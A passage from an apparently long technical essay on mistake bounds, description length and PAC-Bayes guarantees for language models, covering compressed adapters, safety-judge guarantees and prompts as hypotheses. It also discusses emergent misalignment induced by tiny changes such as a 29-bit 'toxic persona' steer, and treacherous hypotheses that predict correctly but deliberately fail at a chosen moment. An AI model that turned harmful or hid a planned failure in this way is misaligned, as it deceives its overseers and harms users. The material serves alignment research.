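Meanwhile, the teacher keeps training on real data. After the last step, the receiver can rebuild the student from the recorded numbers, without the teacher or any real text.

The length of each message depends on how much the two networks disagree. If they agree completely, the first candidate will do and the message carries almost no information. If a batch x is 1,000 times as probable under the teacher as under the student, the student rarely generates it, and when the sender does accept it, its average place in the list is about 1,000. Writing down a number of that size takes about 10 bits, or log2 of 1,000. In general, the message takes about log2(Q(x)/P(x)) bits, where Q is the teacher's probability and P the student's. Averaged over the batches that the teacher would write,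 this is

KL(Q‖P) = sum over x of Q(x) log2(Q(x)/P(x)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a step takes at most KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits on average. With their batches of 100,000 tokens or more, the extra terms are negligible, so the length of the whole code is about the sum of the teacher–student divergences over all steps.

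A biased coin shows the difference from prequential coding. Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5. Sending a particular long series of tosses using the student's probabilities takes 1 bit per toss, while sending some random series drawn from the teacher's probabilities takes only 0.53. Once the student has learned the bias, the second figure falls to almost nothing, but a prequential code still takes 0.47 bits per toss because the tosses remain unpredictable.

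The code is shorter if the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student. The two networks start identical, and the researchers average the teacher's recent weights to smooth out noise. Occasionally they also pause the student's training, reset the teacher to a copy of the student, and train the teacher on real data until it performs as well as it did before the reset. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's, so the later messages are shorter.

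Nobody could send a large network this way. At 0.05 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a divergence of about 26,000 bits, and the sender would have to search through roughly 2^26,000 candidates. But a guarantee requires only that the code exists. To measure its length, the researchers draw batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

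### How long the codes are

Qiu and colleagues first compared the methods on three models, each with 100 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens. One learned web text character by character, another web text in ordinary tokens, and the third small images pixel by pixel. In all three cases, the requential code was shorter than 400 million bits, the size of the weights at 4 bits each, and it was much shorter for the characters and the images. This comparison favours quantization, because it assumes that rounding the weights to 4 bits doesn't make the model worse. The prequential codes were longer than the 3.2 billion bits of the original 32-bit weights.

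The researchers then trained language models on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing. These compute-optimal models took about 1 bit per parameter to describe, and apart from the smallest models, that number fell steadily as the models grew. The codes are much shorter than a network's capacity because ordinary training doesn't fill it.

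Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. The researchers measured the length of each larger model's code when it matched the final loss of their smallest model, and the code became shorter as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. Larger networks learn more from each token, so they need less guidance from the teacher. A group of eight networks that average their predictions also took fewer bits than a single network to reach the same loss. Part of this reduction comes from extra computing, since the receiver has to train the larger network to decode the message.

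The requential results matter more for a mistake bound than the figure of 1 bit per parameter, because they suggest that the description of a given level of skill can get shorter as we add weights. The bound from counting weight settings rises with every added weight. Even the requential codes may be too long, because they include everything the network learned and later forgot.

However, a requential code describes only the student. To describe a model that is already in use, we would have to train a student to imitate it, and the two could differ in rare situations. Suppose the original model misbehaves after a phrase that occurs once in a trillion tokens. The phrase has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 20 billion tokens of the teacher's text, so the student will probably never learn the misbehaviour, and the code won't include it.

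### From a short code to a guarantee about new data

A PAC-Bayes bound turns a description length into a guarantee about average performance. In its simplest form, the loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ, and the n training examples are independent draws from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof starts with a single network that we choose before seeing any data. The chance that its training loss is lower than its true average loss by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²/Δ²). To cover all the possible networks, we divide the permitted chance of failure among them and allow each one δ × 2^-L. By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to δ × 2^-L and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. The guarantee then covers every network in the code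 at once, including the one that training finds.

For example, suppose a rule with a 40-bit description makes no errors on 10,000 examples. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples is then at most about 4%.

Language models need a different version, because the tokens in a text depend on each other and the usual loss has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, mix a small amount of random guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss. Their bound on the extra loss is approximately

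C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C, with C = L ln 2 / D,

where D is the number of training tokens, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

A model with a billion parameters at 1 bit each, trained on 20 billion tokens, has a C of 0.035. If its vocabulary is 50,257 tokens and Σ is 0.39, from the curve that Finzi and colleagues fitted to Pythia models, the three terms are 0.38, 0.07 and 0.26, for a total of 0.71 nats. If the training loss is 2 nats, the average loss on new tokens is then at most 2.71, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. This means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5% on the training data, and the bound guarantees at least 6.7% on new tokens.

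### How bounds for language models became informative

These bounds are usually compared with random guessing, and a bound that is no better is called vacuous. Bounds for language models were vacuous until Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues retrained GPT-2 in a highly compressed form for *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). The bound was 70.76 bits per token for the ordinary model and 12.12 for the compressed one, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. However, the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

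The 2023 bound counted each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted each token instead. With so many more examples, quantization alone was enough to certify models that write well. At 2 bits per weight, the bound was 4.28 bits per token for Meta's LLaMA2-7B and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Random guessing would give 14.97. The larger model had the worse bound because its description was ten times as long.

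Finzi and colleagues used their improved formula in 2025 to show that bounds can get tighter as models grow, provided the data grows too. The requential code strengthens this result. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it gives tighter bounds than 4-bit weights do, even if we assume that rounding the weights doesn't worsen the model's predictions. For a character-level model of web text with 247 million parameters, the bound allows a gap of 0.26 nats.

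More recent work applies such bounds to later stages of training and to narrower tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers updates to models that have already learned from text. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a sharper inequality for models that grade answers.

### What an average can hide

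A network with a low average loss can still fail seriously. In the billion-parameter example, the added guessing caps the loss on any one token at about 14 nats, so an extra average loss of 0.71 nats would allow the worst possible prediction on about one token in 20. Even if we knew the average exactly, we would know little about how the network handles a request that almost never occurs.

The token-level guarantee also applies only to the contexts in the training text. It concerns how well the model would do if the next tokens in those contexts were drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues state that it doesn't cover new contexts, so it doesn't apply to an unusual prompt written by an opponent. They argue that it is still informative because many different words can usually follow the same passage. In a test on GPT-2 models, an approximation of the quantity they bound closely tracked performance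 on other tasks.

Predicting text well is also different from doing what people want. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the original models because training them for conversation made them less accurate at predicting ordinary text.

### A billion bits as a mistake bound

Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, the limit of one mistake per bit holds for any sequence of questions. The table applies it to the network with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The last column uses the earlier assumption that people can supply a million corrections a year.

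| Bits per parameter | Mistake bound | Mistakes per training token | Time to supply the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 billion | 0.8 | 16,000 years |
| 4 | 4 billion | 0.2 | 4,000 years |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.05 | 1,000 years |

The bound in the last row is informative relative to the amount of training data. If the trained network's top prediction were always correct, the vote would predict at least 95% of the 20 billion tokens correctly.

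Real text doesn't always continue with the most likely token, but a Bayes mixture has a similar guarantee. On any text, its total loss exceeds the trained network's by at most L bits. Over 20 billion tokens, that is at most 0.05 bits per token. The network's loss is 2 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits, so the mixture's loss is less than 2% higher.

The bound is of little use if people have to supply the corrections. Text already contains the correct answer for every token, but people have to find an AI system's failures. If every ChatGPT user made one sound correction a week, a billion corrections would take six days. But at a million corrections a year, people could finish within a year only if the description were only a thousandth of a bit per parameter.

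We also learn the length of these codes only after training a network. A developer can't look up the description length of the intended behaviour beforehand, and a network that predicts text well may not have that behaviour. The figure of a billion bits is best read as a rough guide to how much a system has to learn from scratch. Much of that is vocabulary, grammar and facts, which people who correct a trained model don't have to teach again.

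## How small is the class when corrections only adjust a trained model?

People who correct a trained network only have to supply the bits that turn its current behaviour into the intended one.

We fix the trained network before the corrections begin and describe each hypothesis as a change to it. The network is then part of the description language, so only the change takes up bits. If a change of L bits produces the intended behaviour, the mistake bound is L. The target is still the intended behaviour, and realizability now means that some change in the class produces it.

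### From millions of numbers to one

An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers that modifies a trained network whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a correction to a weight matrix W:

W' = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, A and B together have 8,192 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. The total across a whole network is still large. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, at about 3 million numbers. With 16 bits for each number, the mistake bound would be 48 million.

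A later method, LoRA-XS, makes use of what is already in W. A standard calculation splits W into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly W amplifies signals along them. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest directions in two fixed matrices, C and D, and trains only a small r by r matrix R between them:

W' = W + CRD.

Morris and colleagues' own method, TinyLoRA, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

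R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ.

Only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable, and all the matrices in the network can share them, so an adapter can be a single number. The random matrices add nothing to the description if we choose the seed in advance.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

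An adapter made of thirteen 16-bit numbers takes up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. If one of the 2^208 possible adapters gave all the intended answers, a vote among them would make at most 208 mistakes. People making a million corrections a year could supply 208 corrections in less than two hours.

The researchers also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trained numbers | Mistake bound at 16 bits each | Average score |
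|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2% |
| 392 | 6,272 | 54.4% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (the whole network) | 1.2 × 10^11 | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole network, and 196 numbers gave 87% of it.

Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word, needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, supervised training reached 83% with an adapter of 13 numbers and 84% with one of 120.

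Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains many details irrelevant to its correctness, and supervised training has to store them all. In reinforcement learning, the model gets at most one bit of feedback per attempt, all of it about correctness. The model in effect only has to get the answer right in any wording, which takes a much shorter description than matching someone else's wording.

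### What the trained model contributes

Thirteen numbers seem too few to contain the knowledge needed to solve word problems. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer solutions. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a purely stylistic change. It uses between a handful and a few hundred numbers to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it.

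On this theory, the length of the description depends on the starting model, and the experiments support that. Larger Qwen models needed fewer numbers than smaller ones to get within 95% of their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same result.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. Training only a few numbers gave Qwen2.5-7B much of the gain from full training, but Morris and colleagues report that Llama barely improved when they trained fewer than five.

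This could mean that reinforcement learning overlooked good adapters, but Kulkarni and colleagues also searched for them directly. Their method tries an adapter, counts how many problems the model solves with it, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next one. For adapters with up to four numbers, the search did little better than reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B. It is therefore more likely that these tiny classes contain no adapter that makes Llama much better at mathematics.

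Qwen's results may also be partly due to its earlier training data, which Morris and colleagues say might have included similar problems. Its starting accuracy is unclear too, because elsewhere in their paper they list the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before their training, a figure from earlier work. From that baseline, adjusting 13 numbers would add only about three points. The mistake bound holds for any prior, so it remains valid even if a model has already seen the answers. But in that case much of the correcting happened before we started counting, as it does when a language is designed around the target, and the low number is weak evidence about tasks that are new to the model.

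### Guarantees for compressed adapters

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes adapters as short as possible in order to get a good PAC-Bayes bound, the guarantee on average error that tightens as descriptions get shorter. Zhu, Alur and Kang started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and followed the same steps for each of four kinds of task:

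1. They trained a large LoRA adapter, the teacher, with reinforcement learning.
2. They trained a TinyLoRA adapter, the student, to imitate it. The student writes answers, and the teacher's predictions provide feedback on every token. The student has 16 numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in total.
3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

The teacher can be any size, because the bound depends only on the final adapter and not on how it was found. Training the small adapter directly, without the teacher, gave a guaranteed accuracy that was 15% lower on average.

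The last column of the table follows from the paper's formula at 95% confidence:

| Task | Training problems | Size of the adapter in bits | Gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 points |

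The database adapter is the longest but has the smallest gap, because it has about five times as many training problems as the others. In all four cases, the guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points higher than the measured accuracy of the model without an adapter.

The same sizes are also mistake bounds. A learner would make at most 7,987 mistakes on database queries before matching the student, and people making a million corrections a year could supply that many in three days. But a learner that matched the student would still fall short of the intended behaviour, because the student retains only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, depending on the task, and the teacher makes mistakes too.

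The PAC-Bayes guarantees apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang also tested each student on the other three kinds of task, where a guarantee requires a fresh set of problems with known answers. In three of the twelve combinations of student and task, the guaranteed accuracy was no higher than that of the model without an adapter. They note that nobody has yet shown that adapters this short work well on much larger models.

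### A safety judge in 80 bits

Some language models act as judges that label other models' responses as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* covers adapters that adjust such a judge to new safety rules. The smallest adapter for Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge from Meta, has one number for each of the model's 32 layers. Lamb, Torr and Rudner round each number to 2 bits and use a single 16-bit scale for all of them, for a total of 80 bits. With a separate scale for every layer, the adapter would take 576 bits.

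Adapters with a shared scale had the best guarantees for all five judges on all four datasets. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled responses, their bounds guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.9% for the best judge and 22.6% for the worst. Ordinary LoRA adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on this dataset, and their bound was vacuous because it allowed an error rate of 100%.

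Yet the ordinary adapters had measured error rates on BeaverTails 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than those of the small adapters. People who choose an adapter for its guarantee may therefore get a judge that makes more mistakes.

The best amount of compression depends on the amount of data. On the two smallest datasets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, rounding to 2 bits generally gave the best guarantees. On the two largest, rounding to 4 bits did, because the extra length made little difference to the bound and coarser rounding caused more errors.

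These guarantees count missed dangers and false alarms together, so a judge could meet them and still make most of its mistakes on dangerous responses. They also no longer hold if the supervised model, its settings or the mix of prompts changes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner's guarantee covers attacks by users, but only if the examples used to calculate it contain the same kinds of attack in the same proportions as in use.

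### Prompts as hypotheses

People can also change a model's behaviour by giving it written instructions, without touching its weights. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^n possible prompts of n tokens, so with equal weights the mistake bound is

n log2 V.

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each token takes 15.6 bits. A ten-token prompt takes 156 bits, and a 1,000-token page of instructions takes about 15,600.

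Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, so we can shorten the descriptions of sensible prompts by using a language model as the prior. A prompt's weight is the probability that the language model would write it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, did this for prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. They told the language model that the prompt would be about hate speech detection. The five-token prompt "Is this hate speech?" then took 25 bits, compared with 78 bits under equal weights.

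Madras and colleagues used between 150 and 300 labelled comments. With this prompt, the measured error rate was 11.2%. The PAC-Bayes bound guaranteed, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 46.8%, which is barely better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They mention earlier work with bounds within a few percentage points of the measured error, but it used about 10,000 examples.

Madras and colleagues also optimised a prompt for accuracy alone, which produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. It made fewer errors than the short prompt on the training comments (8.7% compared with 13.1%) but more on new ones (14.1% compared with 11.2%). The difference on new comments could be due to chance, since the reported confidence intervals overlap. The long prompt takes 120 bits, and the bound on its error rate was above 100%.

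### Harmful behaviours have short descriptions too

Small changes can also make a model behave badly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, following a setup that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2025. Such an adapter has 10,240 numbers for a square matrix of the model's width (5,120), which take about 164,000 bits at 16 bits each.

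A much shorter description may be enough. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a separate network to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each a direction in which the activity can vary. One of them represents what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers to many kinds of question, and weakening it in misaligned models made harmful answers rarer.

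Picking one feature from 2.1 million takes 21 bits. With another 8 bits for how much to strengthen it, the whole change takes 29 bits, given GPT-4o and the list of features. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. A reward carries very little information, so they conclude that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

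*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before training the model on bad examples, Nadaf had it read identical answers twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity lay along a few directions that were similar for four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions during training on bad examples reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, and all the results come from one model.

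Different kinds of bad behaviour also tend to appear together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight of them in a group of models and found that most of the variation lay along one shared dimension.

If a few bits can make a model misaligned, perhaps a few bits can undo it. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples. But Rao and colleagues found that quick recovery can depend on superficial features of the data. Their model seemed to recover after 40 examples of safe advice, and further bad advice no longer affected it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the effect largely disappeared.

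Short descriptions of harmful behaviour affect which mistakes the learner is likely to make, though they don't raise the mistake bound for the intended behaviour. Suppose one code covers both kinds of change, using 29 bits for the harmful behaviour and 208 for the intended one. The harmful behaviour then starts with 2^179 times as much weight, so it can dominate the vote until a correction rules it out. The learner would still make at most 208 mistakes, but any of them could be a harmful answer.

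### What a small class leaves out

The first row of the table of mathematics scores has a mistake bound of zero, but its model fails on about 60% of the problems. The bound doesn't apply because the class doesn't contain the intended behaviour. Nor does a bound apply to the 13-number adapters if none of them solves every problem, and the best one that Morris and colleagues found still gets 9% of GSM8K wrong.

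We can reuse the earlier bound of about 2.4 × (L + m) mistakes, where m is now the number of corrections that the best adapter does not match. Over a million problems like those in GSM8K, an adapter with 91% accuracy fails to match about 90,000 corrections, so the bound is about 217,000 mistakes. The 208 bits in L account for only about 500 of them.

A larger class can therefore have a lower bound. The 120-number adapter takes 1,920 bits, 1,712 more than the smaller one, but it is wrong on 5% of problems instead of 9%. Its accuracy makes up for the extra bits after 42,800 problems. Over a million problems, using the larger adapter lowers the bound to about 125,000 mistakes. These figures assume that new problems resemble the test problems, but an opponent could keep choosing ones that the adapter gets wrong.

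High average accuracy can also hide rare failures here. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, fixing that answer raises its accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points, too little to show in the measured accuracy or the guarantee.

Small adapters are also limited in the exceptions they can encode. Suppose a trained model correctly answers all but 12 of a million possible requests, and those 12 have nothing in common. There are about 2 × 10^63 ways to choose 12 requests from a million but only about 4 × 10^62 adapters with 208 bits, so for some choices no adapter can correct exactly those 12 answers. A few hundred bits may be enough to change a general tendency, such as the length of the model's solutions or its persona. For unrelated errors, a list of corrections stored alongside the model would work better, with one mistake for each entry.

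## Does the bound survive when a single network makes the predictions?

Halving and the Bayes mixture both predict using every hypothesis that fits the corrections so far. A deployed AI system usually runs one network, and when it fails, its developers train it further until it fits the new correction too. Poland and Hutter treat this as single-hypothesis learning. The target is still the intended behaviour, but training a network with a complexity penalty amounts to searching some class for the most probable hypothesis and then predicting with that hypothesis alone. The experiments of Marty and colleagues fit this account, since total description length closely predicted when their networks would switch from one rule to another.

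### One error each

Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is the target. Each of the others is wrong exactly once, and no two are wrong on the same occasion. A learner that follows one surviving hypothesis at a time may start with the one that fails first, switch to the one that fails second, and so on. In that case each mistake removes only one hypothesis, so the learner makes N − 1 mistakes.

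A majority vote would make at most one mistake. Only one hypothesis is wrong on each occasion, so if all N keep voting, the majority is always right when N is at least three. If the learner removes each hypothesis after it fails, only two remain on the last occasion, and their tie may lead to one mistake.

Unequal prior weights don't remove the problem. If the target has weight w, at most 1/w hypotheses can have at least that much weight, and the learner may have to follow all the others first. It can make up to 1/w − 1 mistakes, which is 2^L − 1 for a description of L bits. For a 40-bit target, that is about 1.1 trillion mistakes instead of 40. People making a million corrections a year would need 1.1 million years to correct them all. For the 208-bit adapters, the bound rises from 208 to about 4 × 10^62.

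### The gap for probability forecasts

Poland and Hutter proved that the gap is just as wide when hypotheses give probabilities. Solomonoff's bound limits the expected total squared error of the Bayes mixture to at most ln(1/w). Poland and Hutter's bound is 21/w for a learner that forecasts with the currently most probable hypothesis.

They also show that the 1/w cannot be improved in general. In their example, the target always outputs 1. The first rival outputs only 0s, the second a single 1 and then 0s, the third two 1s and then 0s, and so on. All N hypotheses have weight 1/N. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, one surviving rival predicts 0 and all the other survivors predict 1.

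The example uses a variant of the single-hypothesis learner that finds the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol and compares their weights. The best hypothesis for 0 has the same weight as the best one for 1, so the learner gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, round after round. Each forecast has a squared error of 1/2. The mixture adds up the weights of all the hypotheses that predict each symbol, so it gives 0 a probability of only 1/N in the first round. The mixture's total squared error over the sequence stays below 1.3.

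The gap persists even for coin tosses. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, take a fair coin as the target. The rival coins land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from fair as the one before, and all the coins have equal weight. The table gives the total squared error when the target's weight is 2^-40:

| Case | Bayes mixture | Single-hypothesis learner |
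|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for any class | at most 27.7 | at most 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Target that always outputs 1 | below 1.3 | 5.5 × 10^11 |
| Fair coin among biased coins | at most 27.7 | at least 1.3 × 10^10 |

The coin total is less serious than it looks, because most of it comes from tiny errors spread over far more tosses than any practical use would involve. After n tosses, the expected squared error of the next forecast is at most about 40/n, so the errors in the first million tosses add up to less than 600. Poland and Hutter call this kind of slow decline tolerable. They regard the other example as critical, because the forecasts there stay equally bad for about 1.1 trillion rounds.

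### When the gap closes

For coins, the gap closes if the other coins with short descriptions aren't concentrated close to the target. One natural code gives longer descriptions to probabilities with more binary digits, so any coin very close to the target needs a long description. The total error is then proportional to the target's description length. In Poland and Hutter's simulations, it was at most half that length, or 20 for a 40-bit target. The total error is also small when the class contains only a few hypotheses. Poland and Hutter leave open whether these results extend to learners that receive an input in each round, as most neural networks do.

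It also helps if the questions are drawn at random from one fixed source. A hypothesis with error rate ε then fits n answers in a row with probability at most e^(−εn). At most 1/w hypotheses have as much weight as the target, so after n answers the hypothesis the learner follows has an expected error rate of at most (ln(1/w) + 1)/n. For a 40-bit target, this bound adds up to about 330 expected mistakes over a million questions.

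A learner can also choose at random among the surviving hypotheses, in proportion to their weights. Its expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/w), as with the networks retrained from scratch after every answer. With a million hypotheses that each make one error, the average is about 13 mistakes instead of up to 999,999. But the bound holds only if the opponent can't see which hypothesis the learner has picked. Anyone who can test a copy of the deployed network can search for a question it gets wrong, and can search again after each retraining.

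### Cohen and Christiano on the logarithmic regime

The one-error-each example came up in a 2021 debate about whether real data could ever produce that pattern of errors. Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) proposed a learner that imitates a person and asks that person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that if each wrong hypothesis fails on a different occasion, the number of requests could grow as 1/w.

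Cohen agreed that a learner following the most probable hypothesis has this worst case, but called it "pretty preposterous" in the real world. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the target would have predicted something else. As long as every observation rules out half of those remaining, learning stays in what Cohen calls a logarithmic regime, and about 40 observations eliminate a trillion such hypotheses.

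Cohen wasn't sure that this regime ever ends. If it does, the remaining rivals are treacherous hypotheses, which could predict correctly but deliberately fail at a chosen moment. By then, the target's posterior weight would be far larger than its prior weight. The number of further mistakes would depend on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' prior weight to the target's.

Christiano replied that the theorem helps less if safety depends mostly on the logarithmic regime. The argument then depends crucially on a claim about how many hypotheses each observation refutes, which the theorem doesn't prove. Cohen agreed and added that it might be hard to formalise the claim except as another assumption.

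They also disagreed about the ratio. For models of a trillion bits, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one. An overhead proportional to the ratio would then be about 2^100, or 10^30. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it.

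Cohen then pointed out that the number of rivals matters more than their weight, because a single failure eliminates a hypothesis however probable it was. Christiano responded that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended model, there should be about 2^100 treacherous models at most as long as the intended one, because the spare bits can hold anything. If those bits do nothing, all the copies behave alike and one correction removes them together. If they set the date of the failure, the result is the one-error-each example with 2^100 hypotheses.

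Cohen's account seems right for common faults. Wang and colleagues, for instance, suppressed broad misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, so each example must have counted against many wrong behaviours. But those faults appeared in ordinary tests. A hypothesis that fails on one request in a trillion agrees with almost every correction, so ordinary data does little to rule it out. The logarithmic regime plausibly describes early learning, but it can't replace a guarantee against rare failures.

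### Does gradient descent behave as though it had a guarantee?

Christiano has argued that the evidence on neural networks is consistent with gradient descent having an online guarantee in practice. If the inputs change, a network may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs fixes this. Its total regret, meaning its loss beyond that of the best hypothesis in a comparison class, therefore stays limited.

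Blier and Ollivier's prequential run supports this, although nobody chose the images to mislead the network. The network was wrong on at most 7% of the images as it learned, while a bound exponential in the length of the network's description would have allowed it to be wrong on all of them.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the bound survives when a single network makes the predictions. Gradient descent reduces average loss, and Li and Teng showed that a nearly perfect average doesn't guarantee good predictions for a rare target. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained also followed the prior much less closely when some of the labels were wrong.

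The logarithmic bound may not hold for systems that act, even if the learner considers every hypothesis. Christiano's Arbital essay *Online guarantees and AI control* notes that a reinforcement learner can't always find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and that its regret must then in general be linear. For example, each failed attempt at a lock with N combinations rules out only one combination, so the learner may fail N − 1 times however carefully it keeps track of the rest.

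### Several networks at once

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compares training a network to a search for the single most probable hypothesis and expects efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks such algorithms could still consider several plausible hypotheses. Kosoy suggests training a population of networks from different random starting points. Kosoy also suggests training a second model to give the opposite of each prediction, then comparing how easily the two models learn.

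In the example where each network makes one error, three networks are enough, because they err on different occasions and at least two are always right. An ensemble helps much less if its members share their errors. With an ensemble of the 1,001 most probable surviving hypotheses, each wrong majority prediction eliminates at least 501 of them, so for a 40-bit target the worst case falls from 1.1 trillion mistakes to about 2.2 billion. An opponent can force nearly that many if the rival hypotheses come in groups of 501 that fail together. At a million corrections a year, people would still need about 2,200 years to correct them all.

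Choosing the members at random works better, because a large random sample usually votes the same way as the full mixture unless the vote is close. Separate training runs provide roughly such a sample when training follows the prior, as it largely did in Mingard and colleagues' experiments with clean labels. But running many large networks for every answer takes a lot of compute. Developers could train one network to imitate the ensemble, though that network might still do far worse than the ensemble on rare tasks.

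### One network that computes a mixture

A large enough network could compute a majority vote over many hypotheses internally, so using a single network doesn't require following a single hypothesis. When Littlestone's learner proposes a complete rule and waits for a counterexample, that rule can be the majority vote itself.

Language models may already do something similar with their context, the text they are currently processing, without changing their weights. Training on sequences from many sources pushes a network towards the Bayes mixture over those sources. A well-trained network should therefore use the earlier part of a sequence to estimate how likely each source is, and average the sources' predictions accordingly.

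*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured how closely a transformer's predictions match the exact Bayes predictions. The experiment mixed two families of tasks for which the exact prediction has a formula. After 200,000 training steps, the squared difference between the two predictions was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts.

That is a good approximation, but two families of tasks are very different from a class in which the target has a weight of 2^-40. Small differences also add up. If each of a network's probability forecasts had a squared error of 0.01, the total over a million forecasts would be 10,000, while Solomonoff's bound for a 40-bit target is 27.7.

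Li and Teng calculate how much extra training data on rare tasks would help. Suppose a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training sequences. If the network's average loss per sequence is within η bits of the best possible, its total squared error on the family exceeds that of an ideal mixture for the family by at most

ln 2 × (√log2(1/λ) + √(η/λ))²

on average. For λ = 1% and η = 0.001, that is about 5.8, no matter how rare the family was in the original data. Individual tasks within the family can still have much larger errors, and the developers must know the family well enough to generate examples of it. Li and Teng's analysis of networks trained on limited data also assumes that sequences in use are no longer than those in training. They leave longer ones as an open problem, so the results don't yet cover a system that accumulates corrections for years.

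## Does a small class help when one mistake is too many?

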